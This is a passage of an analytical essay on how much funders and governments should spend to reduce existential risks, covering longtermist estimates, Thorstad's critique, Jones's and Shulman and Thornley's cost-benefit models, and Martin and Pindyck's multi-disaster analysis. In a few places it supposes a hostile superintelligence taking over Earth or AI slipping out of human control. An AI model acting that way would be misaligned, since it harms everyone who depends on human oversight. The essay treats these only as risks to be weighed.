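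| $100 spent on | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of superintelligent AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |

Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the number of future lives is at least 10²⁴, which allows for space settlement and conscious software. Their smallest figure assumes that ten billion people are born each century for a million years, about as long as a mammal species typically lasts. On that figure, pandemic work does slightly less good than bednets and asteroid detection does far less, so only the AI estimate supports their conclusion. That estimate assumes that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes.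 They admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence on what AI safety work achieves.

If these numbers are even roughly right, no harm of the kind seen in past technological failures is nearly as large as extinction. On the smallest estimate of the future population, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. That is two and a half times the highest estimate of deaths from asbestos in the European Union over 35 years.

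The argument may still justify only a limited change in spending. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure it would hold if a tenth of the world's output were already spent on the long-run future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney write that the standard argument supports only a rather minimal form of the view, although many people hold a far more expansive one.

### What a safer century is worth

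David Thorstad, the critic of the power-seeking argument, objects that high risk and a long future don't go together. In *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023), he grants that future lives count fully and starts from a simple model that Ord had used. Each century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

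v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that a programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which adds up to v/r. The gain is:

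(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

The value of removing a given share of the risk does not depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is higher, the programme removes more danger, but the future it protects is shorter in the same proportion. Removing 10% of the risk gains a tenth of a century's value, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%.

If we measure programmes by how many percentage points of risk they remove, pessimism about risk makes them less valuable. Cutting the risk by one point gains 0.05v when it starts at 20%, and 0.5v when it starts at 2%. Thorstad also lets the value of each century grow, so that the second is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on. Removing 10% of a 20% risk this century still gains only 0.5v. If every century is instead worth v, removing 10% of the risk in all of them gains only five-ninths of v.

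A tenth of a century is still worth a great deal, since it amounts to a billion lives if a century contains ten billion. On the same assumption, Programme A from the opening example, which removes 0.1% of the extinction risk, would gain 10 million lives, compared with the 82,000 it saves among people now alive. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk could be quite valuable, but denies that high estimates of the risk make it astronomically valuable.

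His objection shrinks Greaves and MacAskill's figures. Their smallest estimate of future lives assumes humanity lasts about 10,000 centuries. At a constant risk of 20% per century, surviving this century gains humanity an average of only five centuries, or 50 billion lives, so $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.05 lives instead of 100, just twice what it would save if spent on bednets. However, someone who attributes half of the 20% to AI puts the risk from AI at 10%, a hundred times what Greaves and MacAskill assumed. If $1 billion still removed 1% of that risk, $100 would save five lives. A pessimist can therefore favour AI safety without expecting a vast future, but only by trusting the guess that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk.

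### The time of perils

Reducing the risk is worth far more if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century is worth 1,000v. A programme that removes 10% of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, so it gains 20v, two hundred times as much as before.

The idea that humanity faces a short period of high risk followed by lasting safety is the *time of perils* hypothesis, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and each later century has a risk of s, the gain is:

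fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which can never exceed fv. The second comes from a better chance of reaching safety. With a 20% risk during the dangerous period, a programme that removes 10% of this century's risk gains:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
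|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

Reducing existential risk is therefore astronomically important only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do almost anything to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

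Sagan and Ord expect the danger to pass as humanity grows wiser. Ord thinks civilisation as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individuals don't. Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would cut the risk by the huge factor required, which is 200 in the example above. Even a government acting for all of humanity would care about only six times as many people as India's or China's does, and about 24 times as many as America's.

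Thorstad has more respect for an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In Aschenbrenner's model, consumption raises existential risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they move labour and research into safety until the risk falls towards zero. But people who expect catastrophe mostly blame new technology rather than consumption, and safety technology can be dangerous too, as a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, whereas people who raise money for existential-risk work usually argue that societies spend far too little.

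Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. Ord puts the total natural risk this century at one in 10,000, so removing it would barely change his total risk of one in six. Colonies on Mars would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over Earth. Colonies around distant stars might be safer, but they are many thousands of years away.

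Thorstad deliberately leaves out the argument most relevant to this dispute, that AI itself could end the period of danger. Bostrom thinks a civilisation with mature technology would have fewer dangerous inventions left to make and could use superintelligent advice to foresee threats. On this view, humanity has to survive the danger of losing control of AI only once, so a high risk now is compatible with a long future. But an authority that could prevent every later catastrophe might itself be a catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill describe how a dictator with the first superintelligence could use it to police the whole world and then leave it in charge for good.

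Nobody has shown whether existential risk will fall or stay constant for thousands of years, so a funder can give each possibility some weight. With a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%, the expected gain is about 2.1v, or 21 times the gain under constant risk.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* argues, in reply to Thorstad, that uncertainty about the level of a constant risk has a similar effect. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this at least ten times too high. Humanity's chance of surviving for 10,000 years is about 0.005% at Stern's rate and 37% at a tenth of it. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should put the chance at about 18%, almost all of which comes from the lower rate. The uncertainty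 therefore makes the future longer on average, and raises the value of reducing the risk by a given number of percentage points.

### Small probabilities and unforeseeable effects

The same reasoning applies to chances of lasting safety much smaller than 10%, which are harder to take seriously. If the later risk were one in a million per century, the programme would gain 20,000v, so even a 0.1% chance of such a future would be worth 20v. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that a 0.01% chance of people settling the whole Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected total. Philosophers call it *fanaticism* to let tiny probabilities of enormous gains outweigh any certain good. The blog post *against longtermism* (2020) objects that someone could use such reasoning to justify cutting any charity's funding by manipulating the numbers.

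Thornley's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper reports that they consider this one of the most pressing objections and give two replies. The first is that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences. Suppose a funder would give up the certainty of saving a million people for a 99.9% chance of saving ten million. Enough similar trades would leave the funder with a tiny chance of saving an unimaginable number. To avoid this, the funder must at some point refuse a slightly lower chance of success, however many more people could be saved.

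The second reply is that the probabilities may not be small enough to cause the problem. By their estimate, $1 billion spent on AI safety has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people wear seat belts to guard against yearly risks that aren't much larger. This is a reasonable defence of the estimates based on 10¹⁴ lives, but a much weaker defence of estimates that assume more lives, which also depend on remote chances of settling space or creating conscious software.

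Another worry is that nobody can foresee an action's effects over thousands of years. Greaves and MacAskill agree that the effects of many decisions fade or become impossible to predict, but they think extinction is an exception because it is a *persistent state*, one that lasts a very long time once it begins. A funder who helps prevent it doesn't need to predict what the survivors will do, as long as their lives are worth living on average. If the best action is unclear, the funder can also pay for research or save the money for later.

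This answer assumes that the programme lowers the risk, which can be hard to know. Bostrom himself warns that governments could use speculative dangers to justify aggression or repression, and that clumsy precautions might increase existential risk overall. The problem is much greater for research that might speed up dangerous work than for, say, a telescope that looks for asteroids.

### Discounting and people who might never exist

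Economists usually count future benefits for less than present ones, often by several per cent a year. Part of this discount reflects uncertainty about whether anyone will receive the benefit, and part may reflect *pure time preference*, the view that a benefit matters less just because it comes later. At a pure rate of 1% a year, one life today counts for as much as about 145 lives 500 years from now, so nearly all the future lives that longtermism counts would be irrelevant.

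Many philosophers reject pure time preference because a person's date of birth seems to have no bearing on how much their suffering matters. Discounting future lives would also have weakened the case for acting on familiar hazards. Asbestos takes about forty years to cause mesothelioma, so a regulator in 1965 who discounted deaths at 3% a year would have counted each resulting death as less than a third of a present one. Thorstad points out that critics of longtermism may not need pure time preference. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, the chance that anyone will be alive in a thousand years to benefit is only 11%.

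One can also resist the argument by denying that people who never exist lose anything. On a *person-affecting* view, morality is about making people's lives go well, not about creating more people. Extinction would still be terrible for the 8.2 billion who died, but the absence of later generations would make it little or no worse, so Parfit's two wars would be almost equally bad. Thorstad also mentions philosophers who think future people might suffer and therefore doubt that extinction would be a catastrophe.

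Greaves and MacAskill reply that longtermists can also try to improve the lives of people who will exist anyway, for example by making sure that a superintelligence has decent goals. That leaves a strong case for work on AI but a much weaker one for preventing extinction by asteroids. Even for AI, the reply doesn't fully succeed, because a different future would contain different people. On a strict person-affecting view, nobody in the worse future could complain that a better choice would have helped them.

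Someone with this view can still fund extinction prevention for the sake of people alive today. The opening example counted no future generations, and some cost-benefit studies also leave them out. But the funder would need to be more confident about the probability of extinction and what the money achieves, because a huge number of future lives could no longer make up for a small chance of success.

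### Who makes the choice

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at research centres on humanity's future in Oxford and Cambridge, criticised their own field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). In a later version (2024), they argue that the field's most influential work combines three uncommon beliefs: transhumanism, the hope that technology will turn people into something better; total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total well-being and counts each extra happy life as a gain; and strong longtermism.

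These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. Under Bostrom's definition, an existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach the most advanced technology possible. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts extinction by nuclear war in the same category as a fair and sustainable society that lasts a billion years without much new technology. They doubt that many people would agree. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Yet researchers from a few elite universities, often funded by billionaires, are advising governments about risks to everyone. Cremer and Kemp want the field to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of how bad extinction would be, and to let ordinary citizens deliberate about which risks are worth taking.

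Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular theory may be true, but they argue that relying on one unusual theory is dangerous when nobody knows which moral theory is correct. Bostrom had already argued that concern about extinction doesn't depend on utilitarianism. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought people owe some loyalty to humanity's future as a shared project, and suggests that each generation may have a duty to pass on what it inherited. Cremer and Kemp reply that such ideas explain why extinction is bad, but not why future lives should outweigh nearly everything else. They are right about this, and a funder moved only by Adams's argument would have no reason to multiply anything by 10¹⁶.

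Some longtermists answer that one small field can specialise in their view because other moral views dominate nearly everywhere else. This is a fair defence of a private foundation, but it is weaker when applied to researchers who help write public policy. Citizens' assemblies would not fully solve the problem, because future generations can't take part in them. Some governments have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, but people alive today still have to decide what those generations would want and how much weight to give it.

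### Old harms that last

Dangers with a precedent can also harm people who aren't born yet. Greaves and MacAskill say society usually ignores effects hundreds of years away, with two exceptions, nuclear waste and climate change. Plutonium-239, one of the longer-lived materials in nuclear waste, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so three-quarters of the plutonium-239 we bury today will remain in 10,000 years. Lead never breaks down, and some of what cars emitted decades ago is still in city soil. Institutions can last as well. The governments that built nuclear weapons in the 1940s left later generations with arsenals and military commands, and the International Atomic Energy Agency still operates almost seventy years after its founding.

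Bostrom classifies risks by how many people and generations they affect, and how severely. In this scheme, lead pollution is *trans-generational* because it affects several generations, but most people can endure it. An existential catastrophe would affect all or almost all future generations, and far more severely.

A funder who counts future people should therefore count them for both kinds of danger, although the effect on the totals is very different. Suppose the disaster that Programme B aims to prevent would leave a poison that killed another million people in each of the next nine generations. The programme's expected benefit would rise tenfold, from 5,000 lives to 50,000. Counting future generations raises the benefit of Programme A to 10 million lives, even if existential risk never falls. The long-run benefit of preventing pollution is easier to predict, however, because scientists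 can measure how long a poison lasts but not how long humanity will.

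## How much cost-benefit models say to spend

A government can use the expected-loss rule to rank two programmes that cost the same, but not to decide whether either is worth its cost. Saving 82,000 expected lives is well worth $1 billion but probably not $10 trillion. To compare lives with money, economists need a price for reducing the risk of death. Government agencies already use one when they regulate transport and pollution, and several economists have applied it to catastrophes. Their main calculations count only people alive today or in the next few years, so the results don't depend on how much weight distant generations deserve.

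### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. Economists call that $10 million the *value of a statistical life*. The term refers to what a large group would pay in total for small reductions in risk, not to a price at which any of them would agree to die.

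Agencies estimate this value in two ways, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They can ask people what they would pay for more safety, or observe choices such as how much people spend on smoke alarms or how much extra employers must pay for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wages and European ones on surveys. For 2021 the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

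Estimates of the value of a statistical life depend on the method used. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, cite a study of soldiers' decisions to re-enlist that implies a value of only $3 million to $4 million. They also warn that the measure holds only for small risks. Another study they cite found a value of $8.4 million for small risks, but estimated that people would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death. Applying the measure to a whole country also gives implausible totals. At $9 million to $10 million each, the lives of all Americans come to about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of everything the United States will produce in the next 40 years.

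This matters for extinction because the risks under discussion are much larger than the ones agencies measure. A 1% chance of death is a hundred times as large as a one-in-10,000 chance. At Hubinger's estimate of 10%, the usual price implies that each American would pay $1 million for safety, which is more than most of them own.

### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones begins with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of its GDP, through reduced economic activity, to fight a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. He admits that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4% was the ideal amount. Covid was also already killing people, and the public knew that staying apart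 would slow its spread, whereas nobody has an equally well-understood way to make AI safe.

His next calculation uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American's share of a year's GDP ($85,000). Spread over 20 years, this comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. That is the value of removing the whole risk, which no programme can promise to do, so Jones needs to include how well the spending works.

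In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety. The danger strikes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and people who survive it face no more of it. The model takes the development of AI as given and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. The person should move money into safety until another dollar would do more good as consumption. Jones rearranges that condition into a formula with three factors:

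safety spending ÷ consumption = responsiveness × risk × value of remaining life

*Responsiveness* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious figure, so that a budget 1% larger would cut a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. The cautious case is then:

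0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The same calculation can be done in dollars. Making the budget 1% larger lowers each person's chance of death by one in a million, which is worth $10 at $10 million per life. The budget should therefore grow until a 1% increase costs each person $10. That gives a budget of $1,000 per person, or 1.8% of $56,000.

The full model replaces the fixed responsiveness with diminishing returns. It assumes that some of the risk will remain however much people spend. In the baseline case the risk is 1%, safety work could remove half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time:

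| Assumption | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates four-fifths of it | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive today | 29.5% |

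Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values for the uncertain inputs, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in another third, mostly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. By his approximation, the baseline budget would also fall to zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending were a fifth as effective.

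### Does the baseline add up?

The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Jones calculates that eliminating all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. This is less than the earlier $100,000 per person because only half of the risk is removable, and because people will have fewer years left to lose when the danger arrives. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would eliminate only two-thirds of the removable risk, a benefit worth about 40% of one year's GDP. The total cost would be 158% of one year's GDP, almost four times the benefit.

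The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but compares the benefit with only one year's cost. If all ten years of cost are counted, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys safety worth about 42 cents, and the best budget is zero. It is also zero in every other row of the table except the last, where counting future people justifies about 5% of GDP a year. The cautious case also shrinks, because its $1,000 per person must cover the whole period before the danger arrives. Over ten years that is $100 a year, or about 0.18% of consumption.

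Jones later published the paper as a book chapter and still concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. With the full cost included, that conclusion requires a higher risk or more effective spending than his baseline assumes. If the chance of extinction is 10%, the corrected model again gives 15.8% of GDP a year, because the tenfold increase in risk exactly offsets the tenfold increase in cost. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate could therefore defend Jones's figure, although a 10% risk is so large that the usual value of a life probably overstates what people could pay.

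### The number nobody has measured

Changing how effective the spending is has a less obvious effect. The table below keeps the risk at 1%, half of which can be removed, and counts the cost of all ten years. Jones's model treats GDP and consumption as equal, so a year's GDP here is $56,000 for each of 330 million Americans, or about $18.5 trillion.

| What the money achieves | Best budget over ten years | Share of GDP each year |
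|---|---|---|
| $18.5 trillion eliminates half of the removable risk (Jones's baseline) | Nothing | 0% |
| $1 trillion eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | $3.9 trillion | 2.1% |
| $1 billion eliminates 1% of the whole risk (Greaves and MacAskill's guess) | $270 billion | 0.15% |

Spending should be highest when safety work is moderately effective, though at this level of risk it should never exceed about 2% of GDP a year. It should be lower at either extreme, because work that achieves very little isn't worth paying for, and very effective work soon removes nearly all the risk that money can remove, even on a modest budget.

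The two guesses in the table differ by a factor of more than 500. Under Jones's baseline, the first billion dollars would remove about 0.002% of the risk, while Greaves and MacAskill assume that it would remove 1%. Spending that billion would produce benefits worth about $420 million under the first guess and more than $200 billion under the second, so people who agree about the probability of extinction and the value of a life could still disagree about whether to spend anything.

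Neither guess comes from data. Jones calls his cautious figure for responsiveness plausible but gives no evidence for it. In his simulations, he treats the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate as almost entirely unknown, letting it range from 0% to 99%. Researchers can test whether a safety technique changes how a current AI system behaves. To learn how much the technique lowers the chance of extinction, they would also need to know how future systems will behave and whether companies will use the technique. The model also leaves out the possibility that spending increases the risk.

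### Shulman and Thornley's package

In 2024, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley asked whether a particular list of programmes for the United States passed the tests that governments already use, rather than looking for an ideal share of GDP. Shulman then advised the funder Open Philanthropy, and Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Their probabilities for the next hundred years, taken mostly from Ord, are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade if the risk stays constant. An American's chance of dying in one during the next ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

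Their package includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. It also includes taking American missiles off high alert and funding AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

The calculation has four steps:

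1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year, as if the benefit came only after ten years, leaves $646 billion.

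The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test at a cost of $400 billion. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, and that part alone is worth $517 billion. Most of these assumptions are deliberately conservative. With a life valued at $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3%, and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

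The assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is the weak part of the argument, just as effectiveness is in Jones's model. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours. They judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, which they call a low bar. It might be, but the package fails the strictest version of their test if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points. They also concede that the dangers from AI and engineered viruses may lie mostly beyond the next ten years, in which case the package has less risk to reduce.

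A funder choosing between biosecurity and AI safety also can't tell from an assessment of the whole package whether either part is worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which roughly $300 billion would go on preventing pandemics and up to $10 billion on AI. AI is the biggest of the three dangers by Ord's figures, but it would receive about 3% of the money.

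The pandemic programmes can also be justified without forecasting an unprecedented event. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If pandemics that bad come about once a century, the yearly chance is 1%, and cutting it by a fifth is worth $32 billion a year. The programmes would cost less than that, so protection against another Covid could justify them even without counting the chance that they prevent an engineered pandemic that kills billions.

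The AI part has no such precedent. Its $10 billion needs about a one in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe to pass the strictest test. Greaves and MacAskill's guess is well above this low threshold, but no one has evidence that any particular AI programme meets it.

Shulman and Thornley don't think governments should go much further than ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends. A policy built on the value of all future lives could justify very high taxes for tiny reductions in risk, and they expect voters to reject it. They also believe a cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much. The cost-benefit policy would leave out things that mainly benefit later generations, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation. They think governments should fund these only as far as citizens are willing to pay.

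Lowering the risk protects everyone in the world, but an American agency may count only American lives, which also limits how much spending it can justify. A $1 trillion programme that reduced the risk by 0.1 points would fail the strict test for the United States alone, but it could pass for a group of countries that shared the cost.

### Several dangers at once

Each calculation so far has treated its programme as society's only large expense. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin of the London School of Economics and Robert Pindyck of MIT show why that can mislead. They imagine two disasters that are certain to happen at some future date. Each would halve consumption, so both together would leave a quarter of it.

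The models measure the benefit of preventing a disaster by *willingness to pay*, the largest share of consumption that people would give up, now and later, to prevent it. They also assume that losses hurt more as people get poorer. In the example, the welfare of each period is −1 divided by consumption, so consumption of 1 gives −1, a half gives −2, and a quarter gives −4. Welfare is always negative, and values closer to zero are better.

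If society does nothing, its welfare is −1 today and −4 later, for a total of −5. Preventing one disaster would raise the total to −3 if it were free. People would give up at most 40% of their consumption for this, because living on the remaining 60% would return the total to −5 (−3 / 0.6). Preventing both disasters would raise the total to −2 if it were free, and people would give up at most 60% for that. Preventing either disaster alone is therefore worth 40% of consumption, but preventing both is worth only 60%.

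Now suppose that preventing either disaster costs 35% of consumption. Each passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, since 40% is more than 35%. The results are:

| Disasters prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society does best to prevent one disaster and accept the other. After paying to prevent the first, people have only 65% of their consumption left, and giving up another 35% of that hurts more than before. Preventing the second disaster is then worth only 33% of what remains, which is less than it costs. If preventing each disaster cost 30% instead of 35%, preventing both would be best.

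A second disaster also makes preventing the first more valuable. People would pay 40% to prevent the first, compared with 33% if it were the only one. Because they expect the second disaster to make them poorer, each further loss matters more to them. An analyst who studies one danger in isolation can therefore undervalue preventing it, while several analysts working separately can recommend more total spending than society should accept.

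It might seem natural to deal with the worst disaster first and then decide about the others. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three disasters in which this goes wrong:

| Disaster | Cost of preventing it | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| First | 33% | 50% |
| Second | 20% | 37.5% |
| Third | 20% | 37.5% |

Society does best to prevent the second and third dangers and leave the first alone. Preventing those two costs 36% of consumption and is worth about 55%, whereas preventing the first costs 33% and is worth 50%. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the first, and preventing all three would be better than that. But once it has dealt with the second and third, adding the first costs more than it is worth. Someone who thinks extinction is the worst danger still has to consider how much preventing it would take from the budget for other dangers.

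Martin and Pindyck also used rough figures for seven real dangers, including a very deadly virus, nuclear terrorism and a climate catastrophe, but not AI. Preventing each one looked worthwhile when judged separately. If society is moderately averse to losses, it should prevent five of them and accept the risk of earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. If it is more averse, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck call the estimates speculative and largely illustrative, so the list is not a guide to actual priorities, but it shows that changing the assumed aversion to losses can change which dangers are worth preventing.

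These effects matter only when the spending is large enough to make society noticeably poorer. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $40 billion a year, or 0.2% of American consumption, so a government can judge it without first deciding what to do about every other danger. A foundation's grants are smaller still. But a country that spent Jones's 15.8% of GDP on AI would have less left to spend on preventing pandemics or war. Many small programmes can together have the same effect. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, preventing any one of a long list of minor disasters costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%, yet society should prevent only 17 of them.

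Martin and Pindyck's result would hold even if a government could raise as much tax as it liked, because the result doesn't depend on a fixed budget like a foundation's.

### When the disaster kills people

The 2015 model measures disasters by lost consumption, and it handles deaths with a rough conversion. Martin and Pindyck assumed that a given chance of dying was as bad as a fall in consumption at least five times as large. In their later paper on deaths, Martin and Pindyck build the value of a statistical life into the model itself. If a life is worth seven times lifetime consumption, a death is as bad as a permanent 88% cut in one person's consumption. A pandemic that killed 5% of the population, roughly as the 1918 flu did, would be as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by 26%. (Both figures use the same assumption about losses as the two-disaster example.)

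They then estimate what people would pay to end the threat of major pandemics. If one arrives every 50 years on average and typically kills about 4% of the population, people would pay about 10% of consumption every year. If pandemics are twice as frequent and the economic risks are also more severe, they would pay about 18%. More than a third of each figure comes from the background risk of severe recessions, so the value of ending one danger still depends on the other when one of them kills people. If a life is valued at only two or three times lifetime consumption, people would still pay 4% to 9% a year.

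These amounts are the most people would pay, and Martin and Pindyck note that greatly reducing the risk of pandemics would probably cost far less. The relatively simple rule they used in 2015 to choose between disasters no longer works, because deaths divide the population into two groups with different losses. A government instead has to calculate total welfare for each combination of programmes, and seven dangers give 128 combinations to compare.

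The later model also can't be applied directly to extinction. It gives some value to the wealth that the dead leave to their children or to others. That is reasonable for a pandemic that kills one person in twenty, but extinction would leave no heirs. The model also assumes that survivors go on consuming as before, so it has nothing to measure if nobody survives.

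## Dividing a budget when the estimates are disputed

A cost-benefit model requires estimates of the probability of a disaster, the value of the lives at stake and the effect of spending. A foundation's staff may disagree about all three and still have to divide this year's money. Martin and Pindyck's warning against judging dangers one at a time applies to them because every grant from a fixed budget leaves less money for the others. Funders and their critics have proposed four main rules for dividing the budget.

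### The most good for the next dollar

The most direct rule is to put each dollar where it does the most good. Many funders apply it by scoring causes on importance, tractability and neglectedness. *Importance* is the good that solving the whole problem would do. In the version popularised by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, the three factors multiply:

good per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in funding) × (percentage increase in funding ÷ extra dollar)

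The three brackets in the formula are importance, tractability and neglectedness. It measures tractability per percentage increase in funding, so that neglectedness doesn't count twice. A $1 million grant doubles the funding of a field with $1 million, but adds only 1% to a field with $100 million. If the fields are equally important and tractable, the grant does a hundred times as much good in the smaller one.

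The formula ranks causes for the next dollar, but a funder also needs to know when to stop funding the top one. Suppose a funder considers controlling AI three times as important as making virus laboratories safer. If returns never diminish, each dollar moved from AI to laboratories does only a third as much good, so AI should get everything. The same would be true if AI were only 1% more important.

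Now suppose that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the money in a field does the same amount of good. The value of the next dollar is then importance divided by total spending. If all funders together have 100 to spend and AI gets x, the best split makes the next dollar equally valuable in both fields:

3/x = 1/(100 − x), so x = 75

Of a total of 100, AI should get 75 and laboratories 25. If other funders have already put 60 into AI and nothing into laboratories, a funder holding the remaining 40 should give 15 to AI and 25 to laboratories. Most of its money then goes to laboratories, which it considers less important, because other funders have neglected them. If the others had put 80 into AI, the funder should give all of the remaining 20 to laboratories.

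The case for logarithmic returns comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote about research priorities for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. One of his examples, quoted in *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, is a field with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% more expensive to solve than the one before. If the first costs 1 unit and researchers solve them in order, the first 50 problems cost about 209 units and the last 50 about 2,400. After the first few problems, each doubling of total spending solves about 14 more.

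Cotton-Barratt calls this only a first approximation. Returns may be higher than logarithmic when a field is very young and lower when it is nearly exhausted, and one study he cites found that a square root fitted young fields better. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, treats returns as logarithmic by default, according to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*. In 2021 it assumed a flatter curve for grants recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. The choice of curve matters a great deal to the funder with 40 to give:

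| Returns | Fall in the value of the next dollar when total spending doubles | Best split of the total (AI / laboratories) | The funder's own grants (AI / laboratories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0% | 100 / 0 | 40 / 0 |
| As assumed for GiveWell | 23% | 95 / 5 | 35 / 5 |
| Square root | 29% | 90 / 10 | 30 / 10 |
| Logarithmic | 50% | 75 / 25 | 15 / 25 |

Two people who agree that AI is three times as important could therefore recommend giving it anything from 15 to 40, and nobody has measured the curve for AI safety.

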